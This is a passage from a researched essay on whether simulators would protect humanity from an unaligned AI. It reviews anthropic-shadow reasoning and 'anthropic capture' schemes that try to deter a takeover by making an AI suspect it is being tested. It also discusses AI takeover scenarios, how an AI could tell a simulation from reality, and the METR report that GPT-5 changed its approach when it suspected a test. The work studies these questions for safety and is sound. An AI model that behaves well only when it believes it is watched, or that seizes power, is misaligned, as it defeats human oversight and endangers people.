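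The projects described earlier, in which simulators create varied lives or resurrect the dead, give a better excuse for suffering because they need people with ordinary human histories. Whether the project of creating varied lives would ever include lives like ours depends on how many different happy lives are possible. Philosophy Bear cites Chalmers's estimate that a kilogram of matter could simulate a century of life for 10 billion people. By Philosophy Bear's rough figure for the mass of the galaxy, a civilization that used all of it could simulate around 10^50 such lives. Nobody knows whether there are that many different ways to be happy, because nobody knows how to measure the difference between two lives.

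Another defence is that we consented. Perhaps we agreed to enter this world and then forgot, or the simulators know that we would have agreed if they had explained their reasons. Philosophy Bear acknowledges that it is unclear in what sense the person who agreed would be you. We also don't know what the agreement would cover. Someone who had good enough reasons to accept a world with smallpox and the Holocaust might have accepted an AI catastrophe too.

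The simulators would be responsible for less suffering if much of it never happened. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that they might have given us false memories of it, though he noted that this can't explain pain you feel right now. Facal objects that remembering a painful experience can itself be painful, and that it is hard to see why anyone would plant such memories. A more plausible version is that our world began recently. Schwitzgebel argues that if we are simulated, we should take seriously the possibility that our simulation is small or brief. It might have started only a few years ago, complete with fossils, old buildings and memories of childhood. Chalmers thinks the obvious way to produce such a convincing past would be to simulate it, but Schwitzgebel doubts we can tell whether simulating the past or fabricating it would take fewer resources.

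If the world is only ten years old, the Black Death never happened, so we couldn't count it as a disaster the simulators allowed. We also couldn't credit them with saving anyone from the Cuban missile crisis. We would have only ten years of evidence about how they behave.

A few philosophers use the simulation hypothesis to defend God instead. In Facal's summary, David Kyle Johnson, Barry Dainton and Dustin Crummett argue that if simulators made our world, earthquakes and diseases are the simulators' wrongdoing, which God permits, like human wrongdoing, because he respects free will. This argument may help a believer, but it requires simulators who treat us badly, and we would not want such simulators in charge when an AI appears.

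### Would simulators draw the line at extinction?

Someone who hopes for rescue can best reply that the simulators tolerate ordinary suffering but would not let humanity die out. They would be a little like wardens of a nature reserve, who let lions kill zebras and old elephants starve, but would probably vaccinate the last zebras against a disease that threatened to wipe them out. Perhaps the simulators allow wars and plagues to preserve our independence, or because their project needs a real human history, and would intervene only if that history was about to end.

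There are good reasons to treat extinction as a special case. A society can recover from a plague that kills a third of its people, and the survivors' descendants may live for millions of years, but extinction is permanent. For this reason, many philosophers think the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99% of us. Simulators who agreed could have human-like values and still allow terrible disasters short of extinction. They would also need to intervene only very rarely, which might matter to them if each intervention damaged whatever they were trying to learn or preserve.

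But the threshold also looks suspiciously convenient. Simulators, if we have any, have allowed everything that has happened so far. Extinction is the one disaster that can't have happened to us yet, so history can't contradict the claim that simulators would prevent it. If the Black Death had killed 95% of humanity, the survivors could still say that simulators draw the line at extinction. If no disaster had ever killed more than a thousand people, we might say that they draw it at a thousand. If we choose the threshold to fit the historical record, we can't count the fit as evidence for the threshold.

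The extinction of the Neanderthals around 40,000 years ago would be a better test, because the rule was not designed to fit it. Neanderthals made tools, cared for their injured and had children with our ancestors, so their minds were probably not very different from ours. If simulators prevent the extinction of beings like us, why didn't they save the Neanderthals? Perhaps the simulation started later, or the simulators care only about *Homo sapiens*, or they count the Neanderthal genes in living people as survival. Each answer is possible, but makes the rule narrower and more complicated.

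The rule is troubling because a warden who would vaccinate the last herd but never help a wounded zebra cares about zebras as a species and not about each zebra. A simulator who watched the Holocaust and waited would regard us in a similar way. Humans can have this attitude, but it isn't the concern for the welfare of simulated people that the intervention claim requires.

Even a simulator who kept the rule might not stop an AI takeover, because a takeover need not cause extinction. If the AI killed nearly everyone and kept a few thousand people in a comfortable enclosure, humanity would survive, and the simulators would have no reason to act. They would need a lower threshold for intervening to protect the rest of us, but the lower the threshold, the harder it is to explain why they allowed past disasters.

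### Do nuclear near-misses suggest that someone is protecting us?

During the Cold War, people came close to starting a nuclear war several times. In 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo, and in 1983 another Soviet officer correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Someone who believes in protective simulators might suspect that they helped prevent a war.

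Suppose there were five such crises, and that each had a 10% chance of causing human extinction if nobody outside was protecting us. The chance of surviving all five without protection would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. If simulators were certain to prevent extinction, the chance of survival would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7 in favour of protection, which would raise a 5% prior probability that we have such protectors to about 8%.

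That is a small change, even with a very high estimate of the danger. It would take 29 crises of this kind to produce a ratio of 20. Some philosophers would say that even the ratio of 1.7 is an illusion created by an observation selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Anyone who looks back on the Cold War will find that humanity survived it, whether or not simulators were protecting us. On this view, we should treat the probability of what we observe as 100% with or without protection, so the ratio falls to 1, as it did for the wet lawn when the neighbour's sprinkler was on.

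### Can survivors learn anything from having survived?

The philosopher John Leslie invented the best-known counterexample. You face a firing squad of expert marksmen, blindfolded. They all fire, and you survive. Your survival is a reason to strongly suspect that they missed on purpose, even though you couldn't have observed your own death.

Leslie's story became important in the debate over fine-tuning, the observation that the constants of physics seem to lie within the narrow range that permits life. Elliott Sober argued that fine-tuning can't be evidence for a designer, because we could not have observed a universe without life in it. Jonathan Weisberg replies in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that Sober's view would also force us to reject obviously correct inferences in everyday cases. He thinks the mistake comes from confusion about what to treat as background information.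 The prisoner should count his survival as evidence because it was something he learned. If he had assumed it from the start, it couldn't have surprised him.

The dispute continues. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* sides with Weisberg against the objection from observation bias. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, a forum post, defends the response that we could only have found ourselves in a universe that allows us to exist.

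The same question matters to people who estimate the risk of asteroids and supervolcanoes from the geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the record makes such disasters look rarer than they are. Imagine 200 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption in some period, and suppose that intelligent life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. A hundred planets have an eruption, and life survives on ten of them. It also survives on the hundred planets without an eruption, so 110 planets have survivors. Only ten of those, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was 50%. The "anthropic shadow" is the paper's term for the histories that nobody is left to observe. *Anthropic Shadow* concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for disasters that would certainly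 kill everyone.

If this were right, our survival of the Cold War would be no reason to believe in protectors, because we would see a history without extinction even if the danger had been enormous and nobody had protected us.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories but rejects the conclusion drawn from this. The existence of survivors is also evidence that the danger was low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

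For a longer example, suppose life has lasted for 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Suppose also that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Given survival, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these factors favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Simply counting one eruption in 11 periods also gives a rate of 1/11. Considering only the factor of four would be base-rate neglect, like a doctor interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

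Many people find the shadow convincing because it resembles the case of a fishing net with holes six inches wide. If you catch only large fish with that net, you have learned nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas points out that this depends on where the net came from, not just on whether it could have caught small fish. If you know that someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the wide holes are good evidence that there are no small fish.

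Thomas also asks us to imagine Jill, who lives on Mars and has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She would have survived an eruption that wiped out everyone on Earth, so she can treat the Earthlings' survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so they should reach the same conclusion. Similarly, if Jill had watched the Cold War from Mars, she should have treated our survival as slight evidence that someone was protecting us, and we should treat it the same way.

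Toby Crisford, in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), makes a similar point about decisions. You choose one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive, then have to play again. If you could learn nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer the gun in your hand. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about 50% of the time, while those who switch survive only about 0.1% of the time, because they have to use the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. A commenter who had defended the opposite view later withdrew the argument.

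Survival also counts as evidence under two of the main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. One is the self-indication assumption, mentioned earlier with Kipping's calculation. Under the other, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist, without favouring larger populations beforehand. Jessica Taylor applies both to the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023). In the example, a cold war causes extinction 99% of the time in a dangerous world and 10% of the time in a safer one. Under both rules, people who survive a cold war should favour the safer world by 90 to 1, the ratio of the two chances of survival.

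Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow argument still works if there are a great many inhabited planets and you reason as a random member of only those observers who have reached the same point in history as you. With enough planets, some observers are bound to reach that point however dangerous the universe is, so it is no surprise that you are one of them. But it is hard to define the "same point in history" for an alien species, and slightly widening the group of observers makes the effect disappear or turns it into the Doomsday argument.

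Thomas's own argument also relies on the disputed principle that, in ordinary situations, your credence in an outcome should match its known chance, even if the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas defends a version of this principle in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) and expects some people to disagree. But if we rejected it, we would have to ask whether a series of coin tosses affected the future population before we could use the tosses to estimate the chance of heads. That seems much harder to accept than the idea that survivors can learn from having survived.

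### Who would have protected us, and until when?

The objection about selection effects therefore doesn't undermine the ratio of 1.7, but the ratio has other weaknesses. One is that we may have survived because the crises were less dangerous than they seemed. Suppose you think it equally likely that, without protection, all five crises had a 10% chance of causing extinction or all five had a 1% chance. The chance of surviving all five unprotected is then 77%, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

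Even a 1% chance is probably too high, because most nuclear wars would not kill everyone. Taylor reports an argument by Michael Vassar based on this. If people usually rebuild after a nuclear war, then in a world where such wars were likely, most people would live after the first one and could find evidence of it. A past nuclear war would therefore not be hidden by the anthropic shadow. So we can treat the absence of one as ordinary evidence about protectors who prevent nuclear wars, but not about protectors who prevent only extinction.

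If each crisis had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, and only one such war in a hundred would cause extinction, our chance of avoiding extinction without protection was 99.5%. The ratio in favour of simulators who intervene only to prevent extinction is then 1.005, which is practically no evidence for them. The ratio for simulators who prevent all large nuclear wars would still be 1.7. But they would need some reason for stopping those wars after allowing the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people and ended with two nuclear attacks on cities.

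We also can't learn from the near-misses why anyone would protect us. A kind simulator might have prevented a nuclear war because it would have killed so many people. But simulators who wanted to find out what sort of AI we would build would have had just as much reason to keep us alive through 1962 and 1983, since a ruined civilization wouldn't build one. The unaligned simulator that Miller and Turchin imagine would have done the same. These simulators would lose interest in protecting us once the AI existed, but we would be just as likely to survive the Cold War under their protection as under a kind simulator's.

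## Would an unaligned AI hold back because it might be watched?

An unaligned AI might hold back even if there were no simulators, provided that it considered punishment or reward from them likely enough. Drivers similarly slow down at a speed camera box even when they suspect that it is empty.

Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003, writing about civilizations rather than AIs. If nobody can be sure of living in base reality, he reasoned, everybody has to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even a civilization in base reality, which nobody is watching, would have this reason to behave well. That would strengthen everyone else's reason, and so on, in what he calls a virtuous circle. But the circle starts only if simulators judge by something like human morality. If an AI thought its simulators would reward the most efficient use of matter,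 the same worry would give it a reason to kill us. People who want to restrain an AI this way have therefore tried to tell it what its simulators would want.

### From Nelson's promise to "anthropic capture"

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it on a mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI that is about to turn the Earth into computers to achieve its only goal, calculating some number to 400 decimal places.

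Nelson planned to make a public promise in advance. If the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs and observations, and to run the copy until it had to decide whether to destroy humanity. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it went ahead, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly.

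A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet and would not know whether it was the original or a copy. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of finishing the calculation if it destroys us and a 99% chance if it doesn't. If it also thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a copy, sparing us is the better choice. The example works well because a digit calculated inside a simulation is as correct as one calculated outside. An AI that wanted paperclips might not count simulated ones. It would then have nothing to lose if it were a copy, so it could act as if it were the original.

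Nelson didn't know which promise would work best. On the blog where he later posted *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he suggested an "Open Promise" that left the details to the friendly AI. After a good outcome, people would ask the AI which promise they should have made and then keep that one, if this took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. The promise would have to bring a benefit of similar size, such as lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to 49.9995%.

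The 2012 post lists ways the plan could fail. The simulated AI might escape, or the AI might regard the scheme as coercion and ignore it on principle. Survivors might lose interest in keeping the promise. Nelson also observed that humans never change their behavior because of simulation arguments, and that other intelligent beings might be the same. He noticed the similarity to the case of Dr. Evil and his duplicates. Adam Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but Nelson guessed that Elga would not do so in Dr. Evil's place.

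Philosophers who put the chance that we are simulated at 25% don't seem to live differently from those who put it at 1%, which weakens the case that an unaligned AI would hold back. But people have little idea what their simulators would want from them, whereas an AI that had read Nelson's promise would have a definite suggestion.

Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists it among methods of limiting what an AI can do, alongside confining the AI, restricting its abilities and setting tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. Anthropic capture fits that list poorly, because it leaves the AI able to do everything it could do before. It also works only if the AI suspects it is being tested, and that suspicion makes a tripwire less effective.

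*Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly. It builds on Nelson's proposal and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence to humans, nested inside an unknown number of others. An AI that escaped one simulation therefore could not assume it had reached base reality.

### One planet against ten

Matolcsi's 2024 proposal has the same outline as Nelson's, but the humans who succeed at alignment reward the AI with real planets. The offer could therefore also appeal to an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get.

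To earn its ten planets, a simulated AI that has taken over must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. Afterwards it can do what it likes with the rest of the universe.

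An AI in base reality would grow more confident that its world was real as it spread through space, because simulators would be unlikely to simulate so much. But by then it would already have made itself unable to harm us.

Let p be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose that the only alternative is base reality. If it spares us, it gains ten planets in a simulation and gives up one, the Earth, in base reality:

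expected gain = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

The gain is positive if p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If p is 50%, sparing us gains the AI an average of 4.5 planets. This assumes that the AI values planets in proportion to their number and cares only about real ones.

The AI might also be in a simulation run by someone who doesn't care what it does to us. It would lose no real planets by sparing us there, so this possibility doesn't make the deal worse. For example, suppose it assigns 5% to Matolcsi's kind of simulation, 35% to base reality and 60% to simulations run by indifferent simulators. By sparing us, it then gains half a planet on average and loses about a third of one, so the deal is worth taking even though 5% is well below 1/11. Even if indifferent simulators greatly outnumbered kind ones, the AI would still gain from the deal as long as base reality was less than ten times as likely as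 a simulation that offered the reward.

An AI that cared only about its own survival might give up more. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that was aligned with humans. If it merely spared people, he would give it a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Other AIs might want something that decent people would refuse to provide. Matolcsi would offer an AI that loved hunting foxes thirty planets rather than ten if it hunted robot foxes instead of real ones. He accepts that some AIs' goals might make any deal impossible.

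Even an AI that accepted the deal might kill many people first. Matolcsi would reduce its reward in proportion to the number of deaths, but an AI racing to take over the world would care far more about winning than about a few planets. He concedes that the AI might attack the United States with nuclear weapons if that improved its chances.

Sparing us could also make the AI lose much more than one planet, because keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the expansion of the universe puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach with each year of delay. Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of planets, so an offer of ten would not persuade an AI that expected to lose a year. Matolcsi suggests offering more, since three galaxies are about one five-billionth of the reachable universe, and he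 thinks enough people would give up a small fraction of their resources to save their friends and families.

### A cost of one part in two billion

*Alignment by default* starts from a much smaller loss, taken from an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that an unaligned AI would kill everyone. In the example, an AI surrounds the Sun with a shell to capture its light. If it left a hole so that sunlight could reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of that light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky didn't think such a small loss was a good reason to expect the AI to leave the hole. The post replies that the AI would surely assign a probability higher than one in 2.2 billion to being in a test of whether it spares its creators.

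This threshold is about 200 million times lower than Matolcsi's 1/11, mostly because of what the AI is assumed to lose by failing the test. If it would lose everything it values, a one-in-two-billion chance of being tested is enough to justify the hole. But a simulated AI has no real Sun to lose, so if it cares only about real resources, the most it can lose is the reward the simulators would have given it for passing. If that reward is only ten times what the AI gives up by sparing us, the threshold is 1/11 again. The lower threshold therefore applies to an AI that values its own survival or its simulated possessions, or that expects an enormous reward.

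The post also argues that the AI should refuse to lower its credence that it is in a simulation, even if it finds evidence that its world is real. An AI that behaved well only until it found such evidence would be dangerous in base reality, so a sensible tester would fail it. The testers might also be able to read its thoughts, which would make it risky even to consider whether its world is real. Matolcsi's rule against testing for a simulation has the same purpose. But refusing to look for evidence is a good policy only if the AI already thinks a test is likely enough to matter, and testers can't give an AI in base reality that starting credence just by imposing a rule inside simulations.

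Other small probabilities could also outweigh such a small loss. One commenter pointed out that surviving humans might fight back or build a rival AI, and that expanding more slowly would leave the AI exposed for longer to hostile aliens or a nearby supernova. The post's author came to the surprising conclusion that a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare us, because it would have less to fear from us. That makes sense after a takeover, but humans may be a serious threat during one.

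### Could the AI tell that its world is real?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject a related plan in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had heard AI researchers suggest training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until the AI could never be sure it had reached the real world.

They expect a capable AI to easily tell the real world from a simulation. The real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, including evolved primates who could have built it and far more computing power than it needs to run. Our physical laws are simple and seem to account for everything, unlike the rules of a video game. The AI could also make a brilliant trade on the stock market and watch a billion human-level trades follow. A company could fake that many trades only if they were stupid.

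These are good reasons to think an AI company couldn't fool a superintelligence, but they are much weaker against a mature civilization, which could simulate all the traders. Matolcsi adds that if computer simulations were not convincing enough, the successful humans in his scenario could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky and watch it with tiny robots. If everything the AI can check would look the same in a simulation as in base reality, its observations are not evidence for either. The AI also can't work out whether simulating its world would take too much computing power, because it doesn't know what physics or computers the simulators would have.

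*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* extends this idea to simulators who remove evidence of the outside world even from the logic and mathematics available inside the simulation. That would be much stranger than simulating a planet, and it is unclear whether it is possible. Matolcsi's scheme requires much less, because the AI only has to be unable to detect the simulation during its first days in power.

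Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason for the AI to believe that more advanced simulators care about us. They say the same of alien superintelligences that might one day learn what our AI had done. These superintelligences would deal with one another only when each could verify that it benefited, so they would not treat killing humans as a betrayal that made the AI a bad partner.

Matolcsi answers that, in the case of simulators, some humans have already said what they would reward. He wrote his proposal partly so that an AI would find it and conclude that civilizations like ours tend to make such plans. One person's promise is weak evidence of what a whole civilization will do with its galaxies, but it is better evidence than the AI would have about an unknown simulator.

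### Would unkind simulators cancel out the kind ones?

Somebody might also be simulating the AI to see whether it would kill us. A commenter on *Alignment by default* suggested that the simulator might be a more powerful AI looking for the best way to get rid of humanity, or a company choosing the best opponent for a video game. The possible motives are endless, and the AI would spare us only if the motives that favoured sparing us outweighed those that favoured killing us.

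The post's author replied that hardly anyone would run a simulation specifically to reward killing, and that in most of the other tests our deaths would be a side effect the AI could avoid by giving up very little. The commenter answered that human survival is a very specific outcome, and that an AI which knows nothing about the world outside has no reason to think its simulators want it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that an alien might conceivably be upset if the AI did not kill the humans.

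But opposite possibilities cancel out only if they are almost equally likely and the rewards are equally large. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that simulators would take everything from it if it killed us, and nearly the same chance that they would take everything if it didn't. If sparing us means giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of what the AI could otherwise have, the first chance has to be only 0.045% larger than the second for sparing us to be the better choice. The two chances are very unlikely to match that closely. However, if the second were larger by a similar amount, the AI would have an extra reason to kill us, so the argument depends on which kind of simulator is more likely.

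There is some reason to think the balance favours us. An AI planning a takeover might want to rehearse it many times, but it would not yet have the computing power to simulate a whole world convincingly. Once it had taken over and could run such simulations, it would no longer need the practice. A successful human civilization, by contrast, could still have a reason to reward mercy after its own danger had passed, because it might want to save people in less fortunate worlds. This argument is weak because it considers only the motives that humans have thought of.

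A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal suggested a more specific motive for unkind simulators. An unaligned AI that had won could simulate its own early days and reward the copies that ignored the humans' offer. If it ran far more simulations than the humans did, a young AI would conclude that it was probably in one of them. Matolcsi replied that providing the reward is harder than running the simulations, and that an AI that valued planets in proportion to their number would not outbid humans willing to give up ten planets to gain one.

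An AI that wants paperclips has an even simpler reason not to run counter-simulations. It would have turned any planets it gave to its copies into paperclips anyway, so its offer would add no paperclips, while the humans' offer would. Counter-simulations make more sense for an AI that cares only about survival, since it could promise all its copies eternal life. Matolcsi admits he doesn't know how to analyse that case, though he thinks such an AI would still spare us because it would give up so little by doing so.

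An AI that responds to simulation arguments would also be open to manipulation by others. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* describes an AI, the Oracle, that is convinced it lives in a simulation designed to influence its decisions. A poor farmer objects that nobody would simulate his whole life for that purpose. The Oracle replies that he doesn't exist beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. The post attributes the Oracle's mistake mainly to considering how probable a simulation is but not how much is at stake if the world is real. An AI that people hoped to control through its fear of simulators could start obeying an imaginary simulator with quite different wishes.

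### Who would pay for the planets?

Before Matolcsi wrote, Soares had criticized related ideas in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The post is about logical decision theory, a family of theories on which agents can cooperate, even if they never meet, by taking into account that they reason alike. Some people had inferred that an AI that reasoned this way would leave humanity a few stars. Soares thinks this confuses being able to cooperate with being friendly. Such an agent makes a deal only if it gets more of what it wants, so humans would have to offer it something.

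In Matolcsi's scheme, the offer comes from humans who succeeded at alignment, so it works only if some such humans exist. They might live on distant planets in a very large universe. They might also live in another branch of reality, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so humanity could have succeeded in another branch even if it failed in ours.

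If a share s of civilizations like ours succeeds, there are (1 − s)/s failures for every success. Each successful civilization must then offer simulated AIs a total of more than (1 − s)/s times what a real AI gives up by sparing its humans. At a success rate of 1%, for example, there are 99 failures for every success, so if sparing people means giving up one planet, each successful civilization must offer more than 99 planets in total. The table gives the break-even offers for AIs that value planets in proportion to their number, using Ord's figure for a year's delay.

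| Share of civilizations that succeed | Payment if sparing people costs one planet | Payment if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 3 galaxies |
| 1% | 99 planets | about 300 galaxies |
| One in a billion | 1 billion planets | 3 billion galaxies |
| One in 2^75 | 4 × 10^22 planets | 10^23 galaxies |

Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, so giving up 3 billion of them would take a fifth of everything a successful civilization could own. In the last row, even the smaller transfer would require about 25 times as many planets as the civilization could reach, assuming 100 billion planets per galaxy.

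The last row comes from Soares, who warns that a 20% credence in success doesn't mean that 20% of the branches from our present position succeed. The outcome may already be almost settled, even though we don't know which way. A student waiting for an exam result might think there is a 20% chance of having passed, but the mark is already fixed. If we are now 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, only one branch in 2^75 survives, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for all the others.

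Matolcsi doubted that the odds could be so extreme. A war over Taiwan could stop the production of advanced chips, for instance, and many smaller accidents could affect whether humanity succeeds. He also argued that the reward could come from any civilization similar enough to have thought of the same plan, including one whose history split from ours 200 years ago.

In the discussion that followed, Soares explained that 2^75 was the point at which survivors could no longer offer a star, not his estimate of our chances. He agreed that if history could branch from 50 years ago, 75 coin tosses would very probably be enough to save us. But he pointed out that more distant survivors would have many more lost worlds to choose from and less reason to care about ours. He also thought other parties might make the AI competing offers.

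Soares and Matolcsi disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Soares accepts that kind aliens might reward an AI for preserving us, or at least records of our brains, but he thinks it misleading to say that we would have tricked the AI into it. He also objects that the number of simulations doesn't matter, because a paperclip maximizer would value ten simulations with a reward of ten planets each the same as one with a reward of a hundred. Matolcsi agrees about that kind of AI, but would still run many simulations in case a real AI gave more weight to how likely it was to be simulated.

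The successful humans would also have to want to keep their side of the trade. Matolcsi says the trade is a bad one for a total utilitarian, who could fill ten planets with happy people instead of saving one. He would make it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. But his friends would already be safe by the time he had to keep his side, so he wanted to commit himself in advance.

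Wei Dai replied that such a commitment wouldn't be binding, just as you would ignore a childhood promise to spend all your money on comic books once you were an adult. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on toys. Another commenter pointed out that the AI couldn't be sure what future humans would do either, and argued that even a 50% chance of payment would make the deal worthwhile. That is correct if the promised payment is large enough. At a 50% chance, ten promised planets are worth five on average, so the AI's threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

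### Could developers teach an AI to expect simulators?

Two recent proposals rely on simulators more directly. Josef Habdank's *A testable framework for AI alignment* presents Simulation Theology, a detailed story about why the simulators need us. In the story, a being in base reality is training humanity for work there, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds before giving them bodies. Every human life supplies data for this training. An AI that killed or enslaved people, or made all their lives alike, would spoil the data and might cause the simulators to end the simulation. The AI can't take humanity's place, because the simulators have no use for its kind of mind.

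Habdank gets the idea from studies of people with psychopathic traits. Some found that those who believe in a God who sees and punishes everything behave less antisocially than those who don't. Habdank plans to test whether a similar belief would make AI models more honest. Researchers would start by fine-tuning a model on scenarios that use the story, then look for signs of the belief inside the model, and eventually include the story in its earliest training. The paper reports no results from these steps.

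There are good reasons to doubt that the belief would last. Habdank acknowledges that a model might only pretend to hold it, and that a superintelligence might reject it in favour of a simpler explanation. The paper describes how Habdank designed each part of the story to control an AI, so an AI that read it would have a strong reason to be suspicious. Habdank hopes that the AI would see humanity's survival of past dangers as evidence of outside help, but the Cold War near-misses are very weak evidence of that. Matolcsi's scheme has an advantage here because it requires only moderate credence and a promise that people intend to keep.

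The other proposal, posted on a forum, is that any sufficiently intelligent AI would behave well without special training. A civilization able to release a superintelligence would test it in many simulations first, so the AI should expect to be in a test. On this view, cooperating is the better choice either way, because it lets the AI survive if it is in a test and leads to stable coexistence instead of a dangerous conflict if it isn't. But an AI that was confident of defeating us would gain more in base reality by taking over, so it would still have to weigh that gain against the risk of failing a test.

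The proposal's argument about groups of AIs is stronger. If several AIs considered rebelling together, each would have to worry that another was working for the simulators. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be 64%. This could discourage a conspiracy even in base reality, since human developers could plant a spy too. The proposal predicts that more capable AIs will cooperate more in multi-agent experiments, and states that it would be wrong if deception and power-seeking rose steadily with capability. Like Habdank's paper, it reports no experiment on a model.

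AI models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, the evaluation organization METR found that the model sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. But a model can suspect that a company invented the emails in front of it without suspecting that the whole world is simulated. A model that expects to recognize tests may also behave well only when it notices one, whereas anthropic capture requires an AI that can't tell whether it is being tested and therefore always behaves well.

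## Can any of these claims be tested?

Some physicists have proposed testing the simulation hypothesis by looking for traces that a computer might leave in our world, and others have tried to refute it by showing that no computer could produce a world like ours. Nobody has found a convincing trace, and the claimed refutations rule out only some kinds of simulation.

### Looking for a grid

The best-known search for evidence that we live in a simulation is based on a method physicists already use. To calculate how the strong nuclear force holds matter together, they simulate volumes a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across, replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) assumed that our simulators use the same method on a vastly larger scale and worked out what we would notice.

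A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, because a particle's wavelength shrinks as its energy rises and a grid can't represent wavelengths much shorter than the gap between its points. Some cosmic rays reach the Earth with energies of about 10^20 electronvolts, so Beane and colleagues calculated that the points of any such grid must be no more than about 10^-27 metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. They also calculated a limit from the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, but it was about 3,000 times weaker.

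The proposed test relies on the fact that a cubic grid is not the same in every direction. If the grid sets the maximum energy of cosmic rays, the most energetic ones should arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. But cosmic rays of this energy would be rare even without a grid, because they lose energy in collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. If the grid spacing were much smaller than 10^-27 metres, those collisions would hide the pattern.

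The absence of a pattern would therefore rule out only coarse grids. Physicists today routinely correct their simulations in ways that remove many traces of the grid, and Beane and colleagues think only the earliest simulations of a universe would lack such corrections. Bostrom adds that covering the entire visible universe with an even grid would waste an enormous amount of computing power. Beane and colleagues answer that simulators with finite computers could not make the spacing zero, so people inside the simulation could always discover the grid in principle, though this holds only if the simulators use a grid.

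Finding the pattern would be strong evidence for some unknown structure in space, but much weaker evidence for a simulator. Space might be grainy without anyone having made it that way, and Beane and colleagues mention that a background field with a preferred direction could also make physics vary with direction.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect advanced civilizations, lists other possible traces, including glitches, rounding errors and shortcuts that we might experience as quantum phenomena. As an example of a rounding error, Beane and colleagues suggest that the cosmological constant, the number used to explain why the universe's expansion is speeding up, might be tiny because somebody entered zero into a program with too little precision. They say nobody can test this at present. The idea also doesn't predict the constant's size, so almost any small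 value would fit it.

### Could any computer produce our world?

In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin argued that a common method of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers can't work efficiently for certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect, an electrical effect in very thin materials. Some news outlets reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Quantum systems are hard to simulate because the amount of information in them can grow exponentially with the number of particles. A complete description of 300 particles that each have two possible states can require 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

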